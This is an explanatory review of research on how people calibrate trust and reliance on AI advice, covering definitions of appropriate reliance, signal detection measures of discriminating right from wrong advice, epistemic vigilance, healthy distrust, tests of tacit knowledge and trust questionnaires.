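# Conscious and intuitive judgement of AI errors: how people's reliance on AI is calibrated and measured

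## How trust, reliance and appropriate trust are defined

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise people on medical diagnoses, loan applications, computer code and everyday questions. The advice is often right but sometimes wrong, so people have to decide whether to use it. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) examine how well people make that decision. Most of these researchers want people to rely on the AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

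A person's doubt about a piece of advice can be explicit or intuitive. If a doctor rejects a suggested diagnosis because it contradicts a blood test, the judgement is explicit, because the doctor can state the grounds for it. The doctor may also reject a suggestion that feels wrong without being able to say why, which is an intuitive judgement. An onlooker sees the same rejection in both cases. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to ask people about their trust and doubts (a self-report measure) or count what they choose (a behavioural measure), and the two do not always agree.

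Researchers disagree partly because they define "trust", "reliance" and "appropriate trust" in different ways. The same person can do well under one definition and badly under another.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

In the standard experiment, a person looks at a case, gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that scored how well people relied on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants committed to an answer before the advice appeared. Four papers, some of which ran several experiments, showed the case and the advice together. Without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person who agrees with the AI followed its advice or had already reached the same conclusion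 alone.

Trust is an attitude of willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of automation in fields such as aviation, process control and driving, gives one of the most cited definitions. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The last condition excludes situations in which the person has nothing to lose. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) likewise argues that trust cannot exist without risk. A loan officer who knows that a wrong AI credit score could lose them money can choose whether to trust the system. But a study participant who already knows the answer to an easy question has nothing at stake in the AI's answer, so asking whether they trust it yields no information about trust.

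Distrust is a wary hesitance to depend on the system. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish it from a lack of trust, because a person who distrusts an AI believes it may fail them, while someone who has never thought about the matter has no such belief. Some theories treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can be high in both.

Reliance is what a person does with an AI's output, such as adopting its answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that reliance is behaviour, so a programmer over-relies as soon as they accept AI-written code with a security flaw, whatever they feel about the tool. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. These terms derive from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between the misuse and disuse of automation, which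 Lee and See adopted. Lee and See also acknowledged that reliance is often a matter of degree, and that treating it as a yes-or-no choice mainly makes discussion easier. For example, a person can move an estimate halfway towards the AI's figure, or keep one paragraph of a draft and rewrite the rest.

Trust, an attitude, is distinct from reliance, a behaviour, because trust is only one reason people accept advice. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. People also accept advice to save time, reduce workload, avoid risks or explore what a system can do, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. For example, a clerk facing a tight deadline may accept every suggestion from a system they consider mediocre.

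People's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their reliance on it would suggest. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. It also cites a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisors than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

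*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke with an expert system, an early type of AI program. Information about the system helped users judge how reliable it was, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on the AI did follow its advice more often. The correlation was .425, so their self-reports accounted for about 18% of the differences in how often they agreed with the AI. Participants who used the evidence behind the advice tended to report lower reliance. Questionnaires therefore predict people's behaviour to some extent, but are a poor substitute for observing it.

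Common trust questionnaires also mix trust with trustworthiness. Everett and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the system, and they distinguish how trustworthy the system is from how trustworthy people perceive it to be. "Do you trust ChatGPT?" is about the attitude, whereas "Is ChatGPT reliable?" is about a perceived property of the product, but researchers often average the answers to both kinds of question into one trust score. Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate trust from perceived trustworthiness, or should. Some philosophers object to saying that people trust AI at all. They argue that genuine trust needs a partner with motives such as good will, and that people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair. This may be correct about the concept of trust, but it is less convincing as a description of how people think,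 since people in another preprint that Everett and colleagues cite found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an odd one.

### What makes trust appropriate

Researchers roughly agree that appropriate trust is trust that fits what the AI can do, but they disagree about what that fit requires. Mehrotra and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to June 2022, found 1,697 articles and read 65 closely. Sixteen of these used the term "calibrated trust", eight used "appropriate reliance" and six used "warranted trust". The review found that researchers often use such terms interchangeably. To be included, a paper could define its term explicitly, or implicitly by citing earlier work or describing a measure.

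Some papers define appropriate trust by how they measure it. Wang and Yin, for example, defined it as the share of tasks in which participants used a correct model prediction or did not use an incorrect one, which amounts to the accuracy of the final decisions. In research on human-robot teams, trust can count as appropriate when the person gives the robot the parts of a job that it does better or more safely and keeps the rest. Four ideas have had the most influence on research into AI advice, and their standards for appropriate trust are quite different.

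Calibration is the oldest definition. Lee and See, drawing on work by Muir and by Lee and Moray, call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities, so that a person thinks the system is about as good as it is. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe calibration as the accuracy of a trust judgement at a given moment, and they treat "warranted" and "appropriate" trust as closely related concepts. The moment matters in their account because people who have not yet seen a system at work commonly assume that it is near perfect, and their trust drops when they watch it make a mistake.

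Researchers usually test whether trust is calibrated by comparing systems of different quality. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and co-workers that gave people systems with reliabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% and collected trust ratings for each. If ratings rise with reliability, trust has moved in the right direction. But trust ratings and reliability have no common unit (a 5 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any percentage of correct answers), so researchers can show that trust rose when the system improved but can hardly show that it rose to the right level. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of someone who has little trust in a nearly perfect system and slightly more, but still little, trust in a perfect one. This person's trust has moved in the right direction but is still badly miscalibrated.

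Jacovi and colleagues are concerned with the cause of trust rather than its level. Trust is warranted, in their terms, if the system's real trustworthiness brought it about. They illustrate this with a well-designed screen. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good models and attractive interfaces, so the two often go together. A user who trusts the model because of the interface has unwarranted trust, even if the model happens to be excellent and never lets the user down. The definition comes with a test in three steps:

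1. Measure a person's trust in the system.
2. Change the system's real quality, for instance by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

The more a user's trust changes when the system is handicapped, the more of that trust was warranted. A user who trusted the system because of its interface would report the same trust in the handicapped version. The test is a good way to detect trust based on appearances, and it also works for distrust. It is less informative about individual answers, because a person could pass it by noticing that the system had become worse overall without knowing which of its answers were wrong.

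Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, argue that people need a correct mental picture of the model's "error boundaries", the limits beyond which it is likely to err. Success means trusting the model where it is strong and using one's own judgement elsewhere. They stress that this differs from raising trust, because a high accuracy figure can make people accept more advice without helping them see which advice to accept.

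Jacovi and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how much it could help a user to know when a model is likely to be right. In it, a model chooses between two options for each loan applicant and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. However, it is right more often about some groups of applicants than about others, and an explanation reveals this pattern. The user then has good reason to trust some of the model's answers, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. In the extreme case, the model is always right about one half of the applicants and always wrong about the other half. A user who knows the pattern can then avoid all mistakes by accepting the answers for the first half and reversing those for the second.

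Zhang and colleagues tested a modest version of this in 2020. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 5 cents for a right answer and a loss of 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the participants saw, for each case, how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Participants trusted the model more when this confidence score was higher, even when they had to hand a case over without seeing the model's prediction. The scores did not improve their final decisions, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that a person also needs knowledge that the model lacks. In their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures without effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one study for it. Confidence scores also cannot show which individual predictions are wrong, since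 a model that is right in nine out of ten cases at 90% confidence reports the same score for the case it gets wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the strictest standard in 2023. Raees and Papangelis quote their definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and to act on that discrimination. A person must identify the AI's wrong answers and decline them, which takes more than knowing that the AI is right 80% of the time or that it struggles with rare cases. Someone who suspects an error but accepts the advice anyway, out of haste or deference, does not meet the standard.

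*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls appropriate reliance poorly defined in the literature and gives a common definition that is simpler than Schemmer and colleagues', under which people should agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. If a person and an AI both say from the start that a tumour is benign, and it is, the simpler definition counts this as a success, though the person may never have considered whether the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases that show whether the person can correct the AI or learn from it, so they need the person's first answer. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the simpler approach, ten use that of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a third scheme.

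These four standards leave open whether people must know why they trust or doubt. A radiologist who has a feeling about certain scans but can't explain it could still be well calibrated and discriminate very well. Philosophers have sometimes required more. Mehrotra and colleagues record one definition in which appropriate trust requires justified beliefs about the other party. In another, from Onora O'Neill, well-placed trust comes only from people who understand what is proposed and are free to refuse it. A different proposal counts intuition as a legitimate part of appropriate trust.

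### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration here means the match between a person's overall level of trust or reliance and how often the AI is right. Discrimination means telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, case by case. Zhang and colleagues also use "calibration" for their case-by-case goal. A person can be well calibrated in the sense used here and still be poor at discrimination.

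In a hypothetical example, an AI advises two people on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 80. When they reject its advice, they choose the other answer, so they are always right when they reject wrong advice.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
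| Right final decisions (of 100) | 84 | 68 |
| Discrimination score d′ | 1.53 | 0 |

Two users, A and B, each accept 80% of the advice of an AI that is right 80% of the time, so by overall reliance both are perfectly calibrated. But A accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, while B accepts 80% of each, as if rejecting a fifth of the answers at random. Out of 100 decisions, A makes 84 right ones, 72 by accepting right advice and 12 by rejecting wrong advice. B makes 68, 64 by accepting and 4 by rejecting, and would have made 80 by accepting everything.

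The score in the last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals against background noise. Here the "signal" is right advice, and the formula is

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted).

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers, and smaller shares give negative numbers. For A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is about 1.53. For B, the two shares are equal, so d′ is 0, the value for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong.

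Signal detection theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less sound to a person, who accepts it if the impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. It also assumes that correct advice seems sounder on average than incorrect advice, though impressions vary within each group. The score d′ is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The person does not need to be conscious of the impression or able to explain it, so d′ applies equally to a doctor who cites a blood test and to one who has only a bad feeling.

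If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, d′ also stays the same when a person becomes more or less willing to accept advice in general. Someone with A's d′ and a lower threshold might accept 95% of the right advice and about 54% of the wrong. That person over-relies more than A, under-relies less, makes the right decision about 85% of the time, and is no better at recognising errors. Over-reliance alone is therefore a poor measure of whether someone notices mistakes, because it falls both when people learn to spot errors and when they reject more advice, right or wrong.

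How well a person needs to discriminate between right and wrong advice depends on the AI's accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time gives four right answers for every wrong one, so rejecting its advice improves accuracy only if the person rejects wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. User A rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, a ratio of six, so A's rejections improve accuracy. If the AI improves to 95%, the ratio has to exceed nineteen. At the same rejection rates, A would then make the right decision only 88.5% of the time, less often than the AI alone, despite discriminating as well as before. Even with the best possible threshold, a person with A's d′ would reach only about 95.3%.

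A trust rating cannot distinguish user A from user B. Both have worked with the same AI, and if they learned afterwards which answers were right, both have seen it succeed four times in five. Each could sincerely rate it 5 out of 7. The rating describes a general attitude to the system, but A and B differ in how they use particular answers. Lee and See's standard of calibration would not distinguish them either if both believe the AI is right about 80% of the time. By the standard of Schemmer and colleagues, B fails and A partly passes, though a full assessment would require the answers both users gave before they saw the advice.

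Experimenters have mistaken greater acceptance of an AI's advice for better judgement of it. Zhang and colleagues (2020) re-examined an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Showing people the AI's predictions, its accuracy and various explanations raised both their acceptance of its advice and their own accuracy. But when an AI is so much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues looked at right and wrong advice separately and found that acceptance had risen for both.

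*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also shows that an "appropriate reliance" score can rise without a measurable improvement in people's ability to recognise errors. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised the score by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart.

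All of these scores require someone to mark each piece of advice as right or wrong. This is simple for an income prediction but much harder for the output of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such output can be partly right, or can concern topics like relationship advice and ethical choices, which have no agreed standard of correctness. If a reader accepts four correct sentences of a chatbot's medical answer and a wrong dose in the fifth, they have relied on it both rightly and wrongly, and a single mark for the whole answer would hide one or the other.

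## Theories of noticing an error with and without awareness

The strictest standard of appropriate reliance requires people to identify an AI's wrong answers and reject them. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, doubt that people can meet this standard in the situations where AI is most useful. They argue that people notice some errors consciously, but with others have at best a feeling that something may be wrong. They also argue that appropriate trust should include both.

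### The argument for a sense of when to doubt

Peters and colleagues start from an ideal user, who relies on the AI whenever it is right and never when it is wrong. Their argument has four steps:

1. The ideal user must know whether each answer is right. Someone with that much knowledge would probably not need the AI.
2. The ideal user also faces no uncertainty. Trust matters only when the outcome is uncertain, so it would play no part in what this user does.
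3. The most interesting uses of AI are those in which people cannot always tell whether it is right. There, perfect reliance is a theoretical aim, and appropriate trust can only bring people closer to it.
4. People who cannot identify every error may still sense when to be suspicious. Appropriate trust should therefore combine conscious identification of errors with a "potentially unconscious intuition of when to doubt".

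They conclude that the usual measures, trust ratings and reliance, are not enough. Trust ratings also reflect personality, prior knowledge and the situation, and reliance does not show whether a person noticed an error. In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting deception, people trusted the AI's advice more when it came with heatmaps, highlighting meant to explain an answer, even though the highlighting was random. Those who followed wrong advice may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and relied on the AI anyway. Researchers could ask participants whether each answer is correct, but people may struggle to put a suspicion into words. Peters and colleagues therefore tested visual attention as a signal that does not depend on words.

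An answer is often easier to check than to find, so the claim that an ideal user would not need the AI is too strong. Someone who has puzzled over a crossword clue for an hour can recognise the solution at once, and a programmer can test code that they could not have written. Such people might catch every error and still benefit from the AI. Peters and colleagues accept that people can always identify errors in some applications, but they consider other applications more important. Their claim about ideal users is more convincing where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, as when a doctor judges whether a scan shows an early tumour.

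Partial knowledge is a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose an AI labels 100 wildlife camera photographs, 50 taken by day and 50 at night, as either "fox" or "dog". It gets 48 of the daytime photographs right but only 32 of the night ones, while a user working alone gets 38 of each right. A user who knows that the AI is weak at night can accept its labels by day and decide alone at night. Together they get 86 right (48 + 38), compared with 80 for the AI alone and 76 for the user alone. Trust still matters and the AI is still useful, because the user is never certain about a photograph and does not have to spot a single error. Yet the user can state the rule they are following.

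This user knows roughly where the AI's "error boundaries" lie, as Zhang and colleagues aimed for in 2020. Peters and colleagues cite this aim as an alternative to identifying every error. Their medical example also involves knowledge that a person can state. A professional doubts an AI's classification of a dense breast as cancerous from a mammogram because mammography works poorly on dense breasts.

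The argument therefore shows that people can usefully doubt an AI without being certain that it is wrong, but only experiments can show whether any of this doubt is unconscious. Self-report can capture doubt that people feel, because someone who cannot explain a suspicion can still rate how likely an answer is to be wrong. New measures would be needed only for any doubt that changes what people do without their feeling it.

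### Vigilance towards people and towards AI

Peters and colleagues see a parallel between this sense of when to doubt and epistemic vigilance, the ability to guard against misinformation from other people. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for this. They drew on philosophy, linguistics and psychology to outline the idea for further research, and did not claim to argue for every part in detail.

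In their account, much of this vigilance is unconscious. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also track where the others are going, usually without noticing that they do so, and become more alert when someone looks careless or aggressive. Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and people can trust each other in the street because they are all watching. Vigilance also starts early. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, long before they could explain the mistake. By the age of four, they can predict that an incompetent informant will be less reliable.

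According to a competing theory, people first believe what they hear and only then evaluate it, if at all. In experiments that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in the early 1990s, participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When a distraction kept them from taking in the signal FALSE, they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements like "Patrick is a good father", which are informative even when false, and found no automatic acceptance. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* (Mayo, 2019) reviews further evidence that people can reject false information spontaneously. If this holds for AI advice, people are more likely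 to check an answer when they care whether it is false.

Sperber and colleagues also point to a gap in the competing theory, which holds that people examine information only when circumstances call for it. People would need some way of recognising those circumstances, and that already requires vigilance.

People can direct their vigilance at a source or at the content of a message. A good source has to be both competent and benevolent, and people judge this very quickly. When participants in one experiment saw a face for a tenth of a second, their ratings of its trustworthiness correlated at .73 with ratings made without a time limit. It is hard to say what the equivalent of such a first impression would be for an AI. Sperber and colleagues think vigilance is indispensable mainly because of deception, since other people make no more mistakes than we do but sometimes have reasons to mislead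 us. An AI's errors usually don't come from such a motive. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) think the mechanisms people developed for detecting dishonesty are unlikely to play a major role in how people deal with AI.

Vigilance towards content is more promising because it does not depend on the speaker's motives. People automatically draw on related beliefs to understand a statement, and sometimes those beliefs contradict it. Someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears from Lucy that he is 22 will notice a clash, because medical training takes many years. They have to doubt either Lucy or their own belief about Gil. According to Sperber and colleagues, people notice the clash automatically, but resolving it typically takes a conscious decision, unless one option is so dominant that the other never comes to mind.

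The same thing could happen if Gil's age came from a chatbot, so a reader could begin to doubt an AI's answer before working out what was wrong with it. But this check uses only the few beliefs that come to mind while the reader makes sense of the statement. If the chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle the reader has never heard of, the reader has no belief that contradicts it, so this check raises no doubt. The check is therefore weakest for people who know little about a subject, who may be the ones asking for advice.

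De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction between passive and active processes in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*. In the passive process, team members assess the risk of working together and settle on a level of trust, consciously or subconsciously. The active process begins when they become aware of the passive one and deliberately try to influence it. The model allows for calibration without awareness but does not specify how a researcher would recognise it.

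### Distrust as more than a lack of trust

People may be able to trust an AI while staying on guard against it. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) argued in *Trust and Distrust* that trust and distrust are separate dimensions of a relationship, so a person can feel both towards someone else. They were writing about people in organisations, and defined distrust as confident negative expectations of another person's conduct. Its signs include fear and cynicism, but also watchfulness and vigilance, which could help people catch AI errors.

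If they are right, a single scale from distrust to trust gives ambiguous results. Someone who both strongly trusts and strongly distrusts an AI might choose the middle, and so might someone who has no opinion of it. Researchers would need to measure trust and distrust separately, but according to Peters and colleagues, only 14% of studies on appropriate trust also measure distrust.

The evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions is mixed. Saunders and co-authors used a card-sorting task and interviews with 56 people in two organisations. The card sort gave little support to the idea that trust and distrust exist side by side, though it suggested that they could be separate constructs. The interviewees associated them with different expectations. Wildman, Thayer and colleagues (2025) published scales for measuring each in *Interpersonal trust and distrust at work*, where they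 still described the distinction as a decades-long controversy.

People who seem to both trust and distrust the same AI may often be trusting it with one thing and distrusting it with another. Paaßen and colleagues consider it appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. Likewise, the user of the wildlife camera trusts the AI's daytime labels but not its night ones. One scale would be enough to describe this user if the researcher asked about day and night separately. Two dimensions are necessary only if a person both trusts and distrusts the AI about the same thing, which is harder to show.

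Paaßen and colleagues defend distrust against its bad reputation. They propose the term "healthy distrust" for a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular way of using AI. One of their examples is a health insurer that uses AI to estimate people's risk of illness and raises their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer has reason to distrust it, because the company has a financial incentive to overestimate the risk. This reason holds even if the customer has not found an error, and there may be none to find.

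Peters and colleagues apply the term "healthy distrust" to single image classifications, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In research on individual answers, the term means being careful with AI output without rejecting it outright. Success in spotting wrong answers is weak evidence of healthy distrust as Paaßen and colleagues define it. For example, an insurance customer may object to risk scoring altogether but have no idea whether their own score is correct, while a user with no objection to an AI may still doubt one of its labels.

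Healthy distrust needs some basis. Paaßen and colleagues argue that people can distrust one thing only by trusting something else, such as their own experience. A doctor who knows a disease well can doubt an AI diagnosis that does not fit, and a computer scientist without medical knowledge might doubt it because of artefacts in the image. People who lack both kinds of experience have less basis for doubt. Others have good reason to distrust the system but cannot act on that distrust because workplace rules require them to follow the system.

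Paaßen and colleagues concede that healthy distrust could keep people from using AI that would help them, especially as their definition includes hesitation that comes before any reasoning. Well-founded unease may also feel the same as a mere dislike of new technology, so people may be unable to tell from the feeling alone whether their distrust is healthy.

Ruth Mayo, a psychologist who studies disinformation, doubts that distrust is the right aim. *Trust or distrust?* (Mayo, 2024) appeared a year before Paaßen and colleagues made their proposal, but its argument applies to it. People tend to accept information as true. Distrust counteracts this, but it also leads them to reject correct information and can even make them more likely to believe disinformation. Mayo instead recommends an evaluative mindset, in which people pause to consider whether information is accurate before they accept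 or reject it.

Signal detection theory makes the disagreement more precise. If distrust only raises the threshold for accepting advice, d′, the measure of discrimination, stays the same, whereas an evaluative mindset should improve it. But distrust may also affect how people think. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments by Schul and co-workers in which distrust made people think of ideas that conflicted with a message. Distrustful people also did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies work less well. An error by a usually reliable AI could be such a situation.

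The evaluative mindset helps only people who already know something about the subject, as Paaßen and colleagues stress in their discussion of Mayo's work, and people often consult an AI because they lack that knowledge. People also cannot pause to evaluate every sentence a chatbot writes, so something has to prompt them. A vague feeling of doubt might do so, in which case a little distrust and an evaluative mindset would work together.

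### What would show that knowledge is tacit

A person who gives no reason for a doubt may have tacit knowledge, or the researcher may have asked the wrong question. Psychologists have developed stricter tests, mostly in experiments on learning that did not involve AI. Applying these tests to AI advice requires extrapolation, which an invented case can illustrate.

A volunteer checks an AI's labels for animal photographs. The AI is often wrong when the animal's tail is outside the picture. Nobody has told the volunteer about this weakness, but she rejects wrong labels more often than right ones. When a researcher asks why she rejected the label "fox", she says it just looked wrong.

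Suppose she later adds that the fur was too dark. That may not be the real reason for her doubts. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for a reason they often give a plausible theory of why someone would judge that way. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings displayed in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. To test the volunteer's explanation, a researcher could edit the photographs so that fur colour and the visibility of the tail vary independently. If her doubts depend on the tail and not on the fur, she has given the wrong reason for a sound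 judgement.

But a wrong reason does not prove that her knowledge is tacit. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, found no satisfactory evidence of unconscious learning. They required a test of awareness to meet both an information criterion and a sensitivity criterion.

The information criterion requires researchers to ask about the knowledge that people used. Much of the evidence came from artificial grammar experiments, in which people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and can then classify new strings better than chance without being able to state the rules. Shanks and St. John pointed out that people may have remembered fragments, such as pairs of letters that often occur together, without ever learning the rules. A researcher who asks only about rules will not find this out. Similarly, the volunteer could deny knowing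 anything about tails because she had noticed instead that the AI does badly on close-ups. Her rule works because close-ups often cut off the tail, and she could have stated it if the researcher had asked about it.

*Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) raises a similar objection to the stocking experiment. Shoppers who looked at the pairs from left to right may have preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, they were right to deny that position itself had influenced them.

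The sensitivity criterion requires the test of awareness to be as good at detecting knowledge as the behavioural test. Suppose the volunteer checks 200 photographs and then answers one open question about her reasons. Her 200 decisions could reveal a weak tendency that she would not think to mention. A fairer test would show her photographs of the same kinds again and ask, for each one, whether the AI tends to get such pictures wrong and why she thinks so.

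Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995) looked at people's confidence instead. Their guessing criterion counts knowledge as unconscious if people do better than chance on decisions they call guesses. Say the volunteer calls 60 of her decisions guesses, and the AI's label is wrong for 30 of them. If she rejects 20 of the 30 wrong labels but only 10 of the 30 right ones, she seems to know more than she thinks. But she may be calling a weak hunch a guess.

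The zero-correlation criterion counts knowledge as unconscious if people do better than chance but are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A volunteer meets it if 70% of her decisions are right both when she feels sure and when she does not. But someone who used the confidence scale carelessly could produce the same result, so a missing correlation is weak evidence of unconscious knowledge unless the ratings are good enough to have revealed one. Reber (2013) describes the same difficulty in memory research, where definitions based on the absence of awareness have led to persistent disputes because nobody can prove that awareness was absent.

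Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring Unconscious Knowledge*, distinguished "judgement knowledge", which is knowing whether an item fits, from "structural knowledge", which is knowing the features that make it fit. After classifying each string of letters, their participants reported whether they had used a guess, intuition, a rule or memory. Someone who reports a rule or memory is conscious of both kinds of knowledge, and someone who reports a guess is conscious of neither. Someone who reports intuition is confident in the judgement but does not know what it is based on. When the volunteer says that the label just looked wrong, she is reporting an intuition.

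This distinction matters for the kind of doubt that Peters and colleagues describe. The volunteer feels her doubt, so if it is accurate, she should be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. She would then fail the zero-correlation criterion, even though she could not say what was wrong with the label. A researcher who used only that criterion would wrongly conclude that she had no tacit knowledge. To show that she judges AI errors intuitively, the researcher would need to find that she rejects wrong labels more often than right ones, attributes those rejections to intuition, and does badly on a sensitive test of the cue that her doubts depend on.

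### When intuition about AI errors can be reliable

Intuitive doubts can be wrong. Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein studied experts, such as firefighters, who make good decisions under pressure. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes where they agree. People develop reliable intuitions if their environment contains regular cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before blood tests confirm it, and may be unable to explain how they knew. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts have no such regular cues to learn from. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

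Some AI errors follow a pattern that users can learn, as when a classifier fails on night photographs or on animals without visible tails. Users have far fewer cues when a language model writes an invented reference in the same fluent style as a real one. The pattern may also change when a developer releases a new version. And the better the AI, the less practice people get at noticing its errors. Someone who checks 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 99% of the time will encounter only about ten errors.

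Whether and how quickly people learn of a mistake depends on their work. Programmers who run AI-written code may see it fail within seconds, though a security flaw can remain hidden for years. A wildlife volunteer may never find out which labels were right. A loan officer learns whether approved applicants repay their loans, but not whether rejected applicants would have, so an officer who wrongly overrides an AI's recommendation to approve a loan never discovers the mistake.

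Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was very good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He tested his intuitions by feeling patients' tongues, but did not wash his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. Similarly, a manager who doubts an AI's favourable assessment of a new employee might give that employee little help. The employee may then do badly, which would seem to confirm the doubt.

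People can sometimes sense an AI's errors reliably without having used it before. A radiologist who has compared thousands of scans with biopsy results has learned what tumours look like, and on the first day of using an AI may correctly feel that its diagnosis is wrong. This intuition does not depend on any pattern in the AI's errors, so it will still work if the model changes. People without such expertise have to learn the AI's weaknesses instead, which they can do only if its errors follow a pattern and someone tells them the right answers. If an experimenter assigns wrong labels at random to unfamiliar images and gives no feedback, participants cannot acquire an intuition, so failing to find one is weak evidence about what experienced users can do.

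## What people say about AI errors when asked

The simplest way to find out whether people notice an AI's errors is to ask them. Researchers ask people how much they trust a system, what kinds of mistakes it makes, or how likely it is to be right about a particular question.

### Trust questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most common questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system", and people rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Researchers who study AI often change the word "system" to "AI". Many then reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes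 a 1, and average all twelve into a single trust score.

Other researchers ask only one question, such as "How much do you trust this AI?" Answering takes a few seconds, so they can repeat the question after every piece of advice. But one person might take it to be about the AI's accuracy and another about the company that sells the AI. With twelve statements, such differences partly cancel out, and researchers can check whether people answer related statements in similar ways.

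Researchers validate a questionnaire by testing whether it measures what they think it measures. Ratings of related statements should agree, and trustworthy systems should score higher than untrustworthy ones. The ratings should also fit the theory behind the questionnaire. For example, if trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, people who strongly agree with the trust statements should strongly disagree with the distrust statements.

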